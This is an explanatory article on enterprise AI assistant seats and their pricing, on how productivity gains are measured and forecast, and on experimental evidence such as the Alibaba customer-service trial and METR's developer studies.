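# Do enterprise subscriptions to AI assistants raise firms' productivity, and why does adoption lag?

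## What an AI assistant seat is and how productivity is measured

An AI assistant for work is a program that drafts and summarises text, answers questions and writes code on request. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. Firms usually buy assistants by the seat. A seat, or seat licence, lets one named employee use the paid product, normally for a monthly fee. The best-known products are Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude.

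The return firms get from AI assistant subscriptions is disputed. In experiments on single tasks, such as writing a memo or answering a customer, people with an assistant have often worked much faster than people without one. Yet in surveys, most executives report little or no change in productivity across their whole firm. Many firms have also bought seats for only a fraction of their staff, and some of those seats go unused.

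### What a firm buys

The simplest product a firm can buy is a chat assistant with business terms. Employees use much the same chat window as private customers, but their employer also gets control and legal protection. For a Business workspace, OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing* lists single sign-on (staff log in with their company account), central billing, usage statistics, spending controls and a promise not to train models on the firm's data by default. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* says that Claude's largest plan adds audit logs and company rules on how long to keep data. A legal or security department may refuse the product without these features, although they don't make employees faster.

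An integrated assistant sits inside the email, meeting and document programs that employees already use. The main example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts emails in Outlook, recaps meetings in Teams and builds charts in Excel. It is an add-on, so the firm must already pay for Microsoft 365. Staff without the add-on still have Copilot Chat, a basic assistant included in eligible Microsoft 365 plans. The two differ mainly in what they can read. According to Microsoft's support site, Copilot Chat works from the web and files the employee uploads, while the add-on can also read the employee's meetings, emails, chats and files.

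Both sorts of product now come bundled with agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps by themselves. A Copilot Cowork user describes an outcome, and the agent sends emails, schedules meetings, creates documents and manages files to reach it, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*. A ChatGPT Business seat includes the agents ChatGPT Work and Codex, and a Claude Enterprise seat includes Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

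These products increasingly overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic both connect their assistants to Microsoft 365 and Slack, and OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT that works in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In November 2026 Microsoft released a starting screen on which chat and Cowork share one input box (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). Trials from 2023 and 2024 tested a chat window or an early integrated assistant, so their results do not cover the agents that a seat now includes.

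### Prices and metered use

All but one of the list prices below come from the suppliers. Microsoft gives prices for large organisations in one edition of *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* and for small businesses in another. Anthropic gives the Claude Team prices on its help site. The exception is the Claude Enterprise figure, which comes from *Claude Code team pricing*, a blog post by the software vendor Morph.

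| Plan | US list price per seat per month | What the fee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (add-on) | $30, paid yearly | Everyday chat and help in Office programs; Cowork and similar agents cost extra |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business (add-on, up to 300 seats) | $21; from $18 in the first year on an offer that ends on 31 December 2026 | The same |
| ChatGPT Business, standard seat | $20 paid yearly, $25 paid monthly | Use up to a limit |
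| ChatGPT Business, premium seat | $100 paid yearly, $125 paid monthly | Use up to a higher limit |
| Claude Team, standard seat | $20 paid yearly, $25 paid monthly | Use up to a limit |
| Claude Team, premium seat | $100 paid yearly, $125 paid monthly | Use up to a higher limit |
| Claude Enterprise | $20, paid yearly | Access only; all use costs extra |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | By contract | A shared pool of credits, or a charge for all use |

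As the last column suggests, suppliers moved during 2026 towards charging for heavy use on top of the seat fee, mostly because of agents. TechInformed's *Microsoft adds metered AI billing alongside software seats* reports that GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, changed its billing because long sessions with coding agents had made the old model "no longer sustainable".

Flat pricing is harder to sustain with agents because they can use a model far more than an employee asking questions does. Suppliers measure model use in tokens, which are fragments of words. Under some ChatGPT Enterprise contracts, OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its GPT-6 Sol model. A question with three pages of text attached might be 2,000 tokens, and a short answer 500. That exchange costs 0.4 cents for input and 0.5 cents for output, so a hundred such questions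 a day would cost less than a dollar. An agent may call the model repeatedly for an hour, rereading the same files each time.

Microsoft charges for the use of agents in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026), a report for the trade magazine CRN, gives Microsoft's rough figures for how many credits different tasks use. A weekly status update drawn from a handful of sources uses up to 300 credits ($3), a briefing document with a spreadsheet and slides uses up to 700 ($7), and an analysis of several months of product data uses more. After two postponements, these charges will apply to small firms by default from early 2027. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) reports that each user will then be capped at 4,000 credits a month unless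 someone changes the setting. Using all of those credits would cost $40, nearly twice the $21 price of a seat.

Metered charges could exceed the cost of the seats. At a Microsoft conference in November 2026, Judson Althoff, the head of its commercial business, showed two hours of preparation for a speech, done with Copilot and its agents. The work had used about 10,000 credits, or $100. *Meter Made* (Shelton, 2026) applied that figure to an organisation with 6,000 seats, which cost $2.16 million a year. If one employee in ten did a session like Althoff's every week, the credits would add $3.12 million a year. Shelton advises firms on Microsoft contracts, and one executive's stage demonstration is a weak basis for a budget. On the same figures, though, the credits would cost more than the seats once about one employee in fourteen worked this way.

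Flat fees and metered pricing also give firms different incentives to use the tool. A firm on a flat fee pays the same whether or not a seat is used, so extra questions add nothing to the bill. With metered pricing, it pays little for an idle seat but has to judge whether each task is worth the price. Microsoft argues that metering everyday work leads companies to ration access, and contrasts its $30 licence with its rivals' $20 ones. The contrast is fair for Claude Enterprise and for ChatGPT contracts that charge by the token, because even quick chat replies cost money on those plans. It is weaker for ChatGPT Business. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, the Business fee includes an allowance, and a firm needs credits only if it wants to let people continue after they use up their allowance. Microsoft's licence has usage limits too, though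 the company expects few people to reach them.

Microsoft has narrowed what employees get without a paid seat. In April 2026 it removed Copilot Chat from Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote for unlicensed staff in organisations with more than 2,000 users (Barry, *Microsoft Pulls Free Copilot. Here's What Happens Next*). These staff kept it in Outlook, on the web and in a separate app. In November Microsoft began to limit how much unlicensed staff can use Copilot Chat, starting on the 2nd for organisations with up to 2,000 seats and on the 9th for larger ones. Microsoft does not publish the limits, which can vary through the day, and administrators can neither see nor change them (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*). An employee who reaches the limit sees when the feature will return and, in most organisations, a button to request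 a paid licence.

Seat counts and spending are imperfect measures of adoption. An employee without a seat may still use an assistant every day, and a firm's AI bill may rise because more people use assistants or because a few people run agents.

### What counts as productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Outsiders rarely know a firm's physical output, so they usually use revenue per employee instead. Economists also use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. These three measures can diverge within a single firm.

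Suppose a firm of 50 people writes market reports, and last year it sold 1,000 of them at $10,000 each. This year everyone has an AI assistant, and the same 50 people, working the same hours, sell 1,100. Labour productivity has risen 10%, from 20 reports per worker to 22. But the firm's competitors have bought assistants too, and the price of a report has fallen to $9,500. Revenue per employee has therefore risen only 4.5%, from $200,000 to $209,000.

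Now suppose the firm also bought new computers and databases, so that its capital grew by 20%. The usual calculation weights each input by its share of the firm's income, say 70% for labour and 30% for capital:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth)

= 10% − (0.7 × 0%) − (0.3 × 20%) = 4%

So the same firm in the same year can report a gain of 10%, 4.5% or 4%. Revenue per employee is the easiest of the three measures to find but also the easiest to misread, because it rises when a firm raises its prices or outsources its customer service, even if its employees are no more productive.

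At the level of one person's work, people often use "productivity" to mean time saved, quality, cost or output, which are separate outcomes. Suppose an analyst at the firm finishes a draft in six hours instead of eight. So far, only time has been saved. If the analyst spends the two hours checking figures, quality rises and the number of reports stays the same. If the analyst takes a longer break, the firm's wage bill stays the same and its costs rise by the price of the seat. Output rises only if the firm has another report to write and a customer to buy it.

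An AI assistant can even lower productivity if it helps an analyst finish a draft sooner but adds errors that take an editor longer to fix than the analyst saved. The Licensing Guide's *We Bought Copilot. What Are We Paying For Now?* (2026) argues that a firm reviewing its bill needs to know both how much work the AI took over and how long people spent checking it. Adoption figures don't include either measurement.

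### From purchase to result

Several steps must happen, roughly in order, before a seat can affect a firm's accounts, and researchers measure these steps in different ways. One way is to use telemetry, activity records that software collects automatically, such as time spent in email.

| Step | Evidence that can observe it |
|---|---|
| The firm buys the seat | Payment records, suppliers' sales figures |
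| The employee tries the assistant | Usage records, surveys of workers |
| The employee uses it regularly | Usage records over several months |
| Tasks take less time | Experiments on tasks, telemetry, workers' own estimates |
| The employee puts the time to other work | Telemetry in part, time diaries, interviews |
| The team produces more or better work | Workflow logs (cases closed, software changes completed), trials in organisations |
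| Revenue or cost changes | Company accounts, payroll records; executives' estimates |

No single method measures every step from an assistant seat to a firm's results. Task experiments start halfway through, because the researcher gives people the tool and tells them to do the task, so they can't show whether anyone would have opened it unprompted. Company accounts cover only the last step, where the assistant's effect is mixed with everything else that changed revenue that year. The fifth step, how people use the time they save, is the least well observed. Telemetry can show that someone spent less time in email, but not whether the time went to a client, another meeting or nothing in particular.

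This is also why experiments that find faster work need not contradict executive surveys that find little or no change. The experiments measure the fourth step, while executives in the surveys report on the seventh, and a real gain can shrink or vanish between the two.

### How researchers isolate the effect

A firm can measure how an assistant affects productivity by choosing at random which employees are offered a seat. The two groups are then alike on average in everything except the offer, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the offer. Comparing employees who use an assistant with those who don't is a poor alternative, because keen and capable people tend to take up new tools first and might have outperformed their colleagues anyway.

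Suppose a firm offers seats to 500 randomly chosen employees and withholds them from another 500. Some months later, the employees without an offer spend 10 hours a week on email, and those with one spend 9.4. The effect of access, or the intent-to-treat effect, is the average difference between the two groups, here 0.6 hours a week, whether or not people used the assistant. If only 60% of the offered group ever used it, and nobody in the other group did, the saving must have come from that 60%. Dividing 0.6 hours by 0.6 gives the effect of use, or the local average treatment effect, of one hour a week per user.

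The division is valid only if the offer had no effect on people who ignored it. That condition fails if, for example, they now receive shorter emails from colleagues who used the assistant. The estimate also depends on which tools the comparison group uses. If 10% of the people without an offer had used the same tool anyway, the gap in use would be 50 percentage points rather than 60, and the estimate would rise to 1.2 hours. In a firm where everyone already has Copilot Chat, a trial of the paid seat measures what the seat adds to a basic assistant, which may be much less than the benefit of having an assistant at all.

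The effect of access matters most to a buyer, because the firm pays for every seat, including those of employees who never log in. The effect of use is closer to what an employee who uses the tool can expect.

Companies aren't randomly assigned to adopt AI, so studies of whole firms often use difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changes over time for adopters and for similar non-adopters. If revenue per employee rises from $200,000 to $212,000 at firms that bought seats, and from $190,000 to $199,000 at firms that didn't, the adopters gained $12,000 and the others $9,000. The estimated effect of the seats is the difference, $3,000. The estimate is only right if both groups would have grown by the same amount without the seats. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but a well-run firm may buy seats in the same year that it replaces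 its sales software and hires a better finance chief, and the estimate would then include the effects of those changes too.

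## What a seat must do before a firm's results change

One multiplication gives a rough estimate of what seats add to a firm's output:

firm gain = share of staff with seats × average share of hours saved per seat × share of saved hours turned into output

If a firm gives seats to 20% of its staff, each seat saves 1.4 hours of a 40-hour week (3.5%), and half of that time goes into work the firm can sell, its productivity rises by 0.20 × 0.035 × 0.5 = 0.35%. If every employee had a seat and saved as much, the gain would be 1.75%. The 1.4 hours comes from a workplace trial of an office assistant. The other figures are assumptions. The least certain is that half the saved time goes into sellable work, because researchers rarely observe what people do with the time they save.

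The hours saved per seat must be the effect of having access, averaged over all seats, including idle ones. The share of saved hours turned into output can fall close to zero, for example when analysts draft reports faster but a single editor still has to check them all. On the other hand, the formula leaves out improvements in the quality of work, even if customers would pay more for them.

### The break-even point

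Microsoft charges $30 a month for a Copilot seat. If an hour of an employee's time costs the firm $50 and produces at least $50 of output, the seat pays for itself when it saves 36 minutes a month ($30 ÷ $50 = 0.6 hours) and all of that time becomes output.

The $50 an hour is a reasonable round figure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), US private employers paid an average of $46.89 in wages and benefits per hour worked in June 2026. At that rate, the break-even point would rise to 38 minutes. Office staff probably cost more than the average worker, which would lower the break-even point. For a small firm paying $21 a seat, it is 25 minutes at $50 an hour.

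Few firms will turn every saved minute into output. If half the saved time is lost, a seat has to save 72 minutes a month to break even. An employee who saves 1.4 hours a week saves about six hours a month, so the seat still returns five times its price. It would break even if only a tenth of the saved time became output.

A seat can easily pay for itself while the firm's gain is too small to see. On these figures, a firm of 1,000 people with 200 seats would pay $72,000 a year for them and save 14,560 hours. The half of those hours that becomes output would be worth $364,000, about five times what the seats cost, but only 0.35% of the $104 million the firm spends on labour each year. If the seats only broke even, the gain would be 0.07%.

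The fee leaves out some costs. A day of training takes eight hours of an employee's time, worth $400 at the same hourly rate, more than the seat's $360 annual price. Metered agents and the Microsoft 365 subscription cost extra. Since 1 December 2026 firms have been able to buy Copilot without that subscription, but Microsoft's *Expanding the availability of Copilot* (2026) gives no price. That version also isn't linked to an employee's work emails and meetings.

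Firms' actual AI budgets suggest an equally low bar. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives around the end of 2025. The median firm with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $258. These budgets cover all AI spending, including hardware, but most of the money goes to subscriptions, services and training. At $50 an hour, the smaller firm would recover its spending with about seven extra hours of output per employee per year, or roughly a third of one percent of working time. The larger firm would need about five hours, or roughly a quarter of one percent. Gains that small can justify the purchase without any executive noticing a change in the firm's results.

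### Why a real gain is hard to detect

Comparing many firms may not reveal the gain easily, because revenue per employee also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a large new contract or a lost customer. If, for illustration, its annual growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about two-thirds of firms fall within 20 points of the average. The true spread depends on the industry and the size of the firms.

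The researcher compares firms that have seats with firms that don't. The number needed is:

firms in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, which is the chance that the study reports an effect when seats have none. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups. For an effect of 1%, the calculation is 2 × 7.84 × 20², or about 6,300 firms in each group.

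| True effect on revenue per employee | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 250 |
| 1.75% (the example firm with seats for everyone) | 2,050 |
| 1% | 6,300 |
| 0.35% (the example firm with seats for 20%) | 51,000 |

The number of firms a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If firms give seats to a fifth of their staff instead of all of them, the effect is a fifth as large and the study needs 25 times as many firms. With 200 firms in each group, a researcher could reliably detect only effects of about 5.6% or more. If such a study finds no effect, seats may still have raised productivity by 2%, which would be a very good return on $30 a month.

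The study would need only a quarter as many firms if the researcher could use several years of records to predict each firm's growth and so halve the unexplained spread to 10%. Outcomes closer to the work, such as the hours employees spend on email, need even smaller samples because the assistant changes them by a larger fraction and fewer outside events affect them.

A larger sample wouldn't fix a biased comparison, though. If the adopters would have grown one percentage point faster even without AI, a study of a million firms would produce a very precise estimate that still included that extra point as an effect of AI.

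### The productivity J-curve

So far the gain has been small but immediate, though some of it may also arrive late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this Solow's paradox. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put growth in US labour productivity at 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, and 1% from 2008 to 2017. The faster growth therefore began almost a decade after Solow's remark. The later slowdown extended beyond the US. Syverson (2022), in a set of slides called *The Productivity J-Curve*, counted slower growth after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

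Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, proposed an explanation for such delays. To get much out of a new general-purpose technology, a firm has to train people and redesign how they work. This takes a lot of paid time, but accountants mostly don't record the result as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore too low while the firm is investing and too high once the investment pays off, so its path on a graph looks like a J.

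Suppose the 50 employees who write 1,000 market reports a year spend a tenth of one year learning to use their assistants, cleaning up the firm's files and changing how drafts reach the editor. They write only 900 reports that year, so measured output per worker falls 10%, from 20 reports to 18, although the missing hours went into building a better way of working. The next year everyone returns to writing reports, and the new method lets them produce 1,100. Measured output per worker rises 22%, from 18 reports to 22. This overstates the productivity gain, because some of the output comes from the method they built the year before, an asset that wasn't counted.

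For one type of capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' formula for the error is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (M − 1) × (investment ÷ output) × (growth of investment − growth of capital stock)

M is the total value of recorded and unrecorded investment per dollar of recorded investment. Suppose recorded investment in AI is 1% of output and each dollar brings another $2 of unrecorded training and redesign, so M is 3. If investment grows 30% a year while the capital stock grows 10%, true TFP growth is higher than measured TFP growth by 2 × 1% × 20%, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5% a year while the stock grows 15%, measured TFP growth is too high by 0.2 points. When the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms still spend heavily on training.

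The history of electricity fits this account. Aghion and Bunel write that factories adopting electricity first kept their old layout, with machines lined up along one central shaft. The large gains began in the 1910s, when small motors let owners place each machine where it suited the work.

In a 2002 study of US firms, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the link between computers and higher productivity was strongest in firms that had also reorganised their work and employed skilled people. In work that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, each dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of a firm's market value. The computers alone would not be worth that much, so the economists attribute most of the difference to the skills and working methods built around them. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about $4 to $20. Another possible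 explanation is that investors value well-run firms highly and those firms also buy more computers.

The published version of the J-curve paper (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) applied the method to the US economy. It estimated that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level after counting the hidden assets that came with computer hardware and software. If that is right, unrecorded investment can distort productivity figures by far more than the gains AI seats might bring.

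It is less clear whether the J-curve describes AI subscriptions. Firms rent their seats, so they may record little investment, and the hidden investment would be staff time. Baslandze and colleagues see signs of a delay in their survey. They asked executives how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get a productivity gain of 0.6% in 2025. The same executives gave higher figures when they estimated the gain in output per worker directly. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is probably improvement that has not yet reached revenue. They note that the gains executives reported directly for 2025 were close to those implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026.

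But the executives who reported gains also made those forecasts. Executives who overrate AI would both report big gains now and expect revenue to follow, so we can't tell from the survey whether their answers reflect a J-curve or optimism. Actual revenue figures for 2026 and 2027 would be a better guide.

The J-curve is easy to misuse as an excuse, because any disappointing result can be explained as the early dip before the gains. The predicted timing of those gains also depends on the chosen starting date. Aghion and Bunel apply electricity's thirty-year delay to AI, counting from when machine learning took off in the 1990s, and conclude that the gains should arrive in the next few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would move them to the 2050s.

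Still, the theory makes testable predictions. Any dip should be deepest at firms that put the most staff time into training and redesign. Those firms should then pull ahead of similar firms once their spending levels off. If they finished reorganising years ago and still haven't pulled ahead, the theory is wrong about them. A firm that bought seats and changed nothing else has made no hidden investment, so the J-curve gives no reason to expect a later rise. Researchers have started to look for these patterns in company accounts.

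### One formula, two forecasts

Economists forecast AI's effect on whole economies with a multiplication much like the one for seats. Haskel and Corrado call the method "task accounting". It rests on Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of GDP. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and Aghion and Bunel both use this version:

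TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × average labour-cost saving × labour's share of value added in those tasks

The forecasts differ by a factor of ten. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers enter their own.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
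|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Average labour-cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Three differences explain the gap. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is three times Acemoglu's, and their share of tasks where AI is profitable is about twice as large. Together these account for a factor of 6.5. The size of the saving, which experiments with AI assistants measure, multiplies the gap by only another 1.5.

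The exposure figures differ because researchers define exposure differently. Studies that go through the tasks in each job find that AI could affect nearly 20% of those tasks. The 60% figure comes from a study of the abilities jobs require. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP.

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how often it would pay US firms to use the technology at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel object that prices will change over ten years. If computing costs fall 22% a year, the same study projects a share of about 50%. The objection is strong, since a ten-year forecast should allow for cheaper computing. But both percentages are doubtful guides to assistants that read and write text, because they come from computer vision.

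To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain among customer service staff and a 40% gain in a writing experiment. Aghion and Bunel added a programming experiment with a 56% gain, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow. For customer service, they used a later figure of about 25%, measured after staff had had time to get used to the tool. All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't measure what AI agents save.

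Aghion and Bunel get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they combine the lowest and highest values they consider defensible. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper with a more detailed model of how industries supply one another, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points. The MIT Stone Center also gives three scenarios from a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic hosts on its website, with gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% by 2030. In the most extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60% of those cases, and productivity more than doubles each time they do.

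These forecasts could be too low because they leave out AI's potential to speed up research and invention. They may also be too high because they don't adjust for the share of saved time that becomes output. That may be reasonable for an economy over ten years, since a firm that needs fewer hours for the same work can eventually hire fewer people, leaving others free to work elsewhere. But an analyst who finishes 17 minutes early each day doesn't free anyone for another job. If only half of the savings in Aghion and Bunel's forecast turned into output, the ten-year gain would be 3.4% instead of 6.8%.

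## Experiments on single tasks and single jobs

The savings in those forecasts come from studies that compare people doing the same work with and without an AI assistant. Three of these studies, all first published in 2023, set expectations for later research. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals short writing tasks and let some use ChatGPT. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that quality rose by 0.45 standard deviations and the time taken fell by 0.83 standard deviations. If quality scores follow a bell curve, that gain in quality would move an average writer above about two-thirds of the people working without AI.

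Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with access to it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. On a task that the researchers expected to be beyond the model, consultants with AI did worse than those without. The researchers call the limit of the model's abilities a "jagged technological frontier", because a model can do well at one task and badly at another that looks no harder. The average gain in an experiment therefore depends on which tasks the researchers pick.

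Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents doing their regular work while a company rolled out an assistant based on a GPT model. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30–34%, and the most experienced gained little.

### Faster chats, but no fewer repeat contacts

Issues resolved per hour is a good measure only if the issues stay resolved. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, could check this because the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba records whether a customer comes back with the same problem within three days.

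For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an assistant to a randomly chosen 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. The company had developed the assistant in 2023 from its own Qwen language models. During a chat, the agent saw one line naming the customer's problem and another proposing a solution. The agent could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

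| Outcome | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 35.5 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of rated chats scoring 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | 38% | No significant change | No significant change |

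The effects of using the assistant are about four times the effects of having access to it, because agents used a suggestion in only 21.5% of chats and 18% of the agents with access never used the assistant.

Access to the assistant shortened the step it was designed for by nearly 8%, but shortened the whole chat by only about 1%, or five seconds out of almost eight minutes. Much of a chat is spent waiting for the customer to reply or for a seller to approve a refund, and the assistant could do little to shorten either wait. Agents also handled between two and three chats at once, so ending a chat five seconds earlier did not free five seconds of an agent's time.

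Ni and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why repeat contacts didn't change. Alibaba's rules determine what an agent may offer a customer, and those rules stayed the same. The assistant helped agents understand the problem sooner and explain the answer better, but it didn't change what they could offer. Happier customers may still be worth money to Alibaba, but a support desk that measured only speed and ratings could easily conclude that it had eliminated work even though the same customers were still coming back.

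### Who gains, and what they keep

In all three early studies, weaker performers gained most. Among the consultants, the lower half improved by about 43% and the upper half by 17%. At Alibaba, the best agents got worse. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. The top fifth's customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant led these agents to switch between chats more, so customers waited longer for replies. Replies did slow down, but the evidence for more switching is weak.

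Luck may explain part of these swings, both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by four weeks of ratings, so some agents would have been at the bottom through bad luck and recovered without help. Among bottom-ranked agents with the assistant, the average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect of the assistant is almost exactly as large as that rise, which leaves no room for an ordinary recovery.

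Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with more and less education. Between September and November 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, with a short report attached. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

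Access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for people who had finished school but completed less than half of any further course, and by 0.83 for people with more education. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations. A language model graded the answers, which might favour text written by another model, but two students who marked a tenth of the answers by hand gave similar scores.

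The time savings were much smaller. People with less education saved about a minute out of 10.7, and people with more education saved a minute and a half out of 10.4, a reduction of 9% to 15%. A firm that measured only time would have missed most of the improvement.

These figures measure the effect of being offered the assistant. About 84% of those offered it used it, while an estimated 13% of the comparison group used AI anyway, apparently breaking the rules. For the less educated group, the difference in use was 70 percentage points, so the effect of using AI would be about 1.8 standard deviations (1.24 ÷ 0.70).

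Straight after the task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and answer two questions about the material. The less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and for the more educated the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that people had not just copied the AI's answer without reading it, because they should then have scored lower than those who had worked it out themselves.

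Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent a long time on the task got the same marks as those who spent a short time. On a later test without the assistant, those who had spent longer scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher. People chose how long to spend, so the more conscientious ones might have done better anyway. The test also came only minutes after the task and covered the same business problem, so it measured what people had understood and remembered. Experiments on training would be needed to show whether they would solve a new problem better a month later.

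### Developers who thought they were faster

These studies all measured people's work, but firms often just ask their staff how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which found that the answers can be badly wrong. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools during the trial, from February to June 2025.

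Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The trial measured task times from the participants' own records, so they knew how long each task had taken. But someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they can only guess how much time they saved.

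We can be more confident that the programmers misjudged the effect than that AI slows programmers down. The slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, and a re-analysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, puts the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79%. The programmers also averaged five years' experience with their project, which left less for an assistant to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before.

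METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so the results don't rule out zero effect for either group.

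METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. So the trial lost the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

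Without a good comparison group, researchers have gone back to surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but respondents thought AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason is that AI makes it tempting to take on tasks that would otherwise not be worth the time, such as making an interactive chart that takes a day to program by hand but hardly matters to the project. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

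Estimates based on computer records can also mislead. In another study, METR (2026) used a language model to read records of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and the resulting gains ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. Several of the staff gave lower estimates. METR treats the figures as a rough upper limit, partly because they include work that nobody would have done without AI.

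So a firm should check its employees' estimates against another measure, ideally by withholding the tool from some people or tasks. But subtracting 40 percentage points from every survey estimate would be a mistake. The only study METR knows of that compares estimated and measured time savings for the same people is its own 2025 trial, which had 16 participants.

### From a set task to a seat

Even a carefully measured gain on one task is a poor guide to how much a subscription will save, because researchers often choose tasks that suit the tool. The 56% gain in programming that Aghion and Bunel included in their forecast comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023), in which programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible, some with GitHub Copilot. As Becker and colleagues point out, a basic web server is unlike most software work, and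 the model's training data probably included many similar ones. Participants could also see the tests their program had to pass, whereas at work, finding out what a program should do may be a large part of the job.

Cruces and colleagues used a less artificial task, but they had already loaded the business report into the assistant. An employee would have to find the report first, and might not be allowed to upload it.

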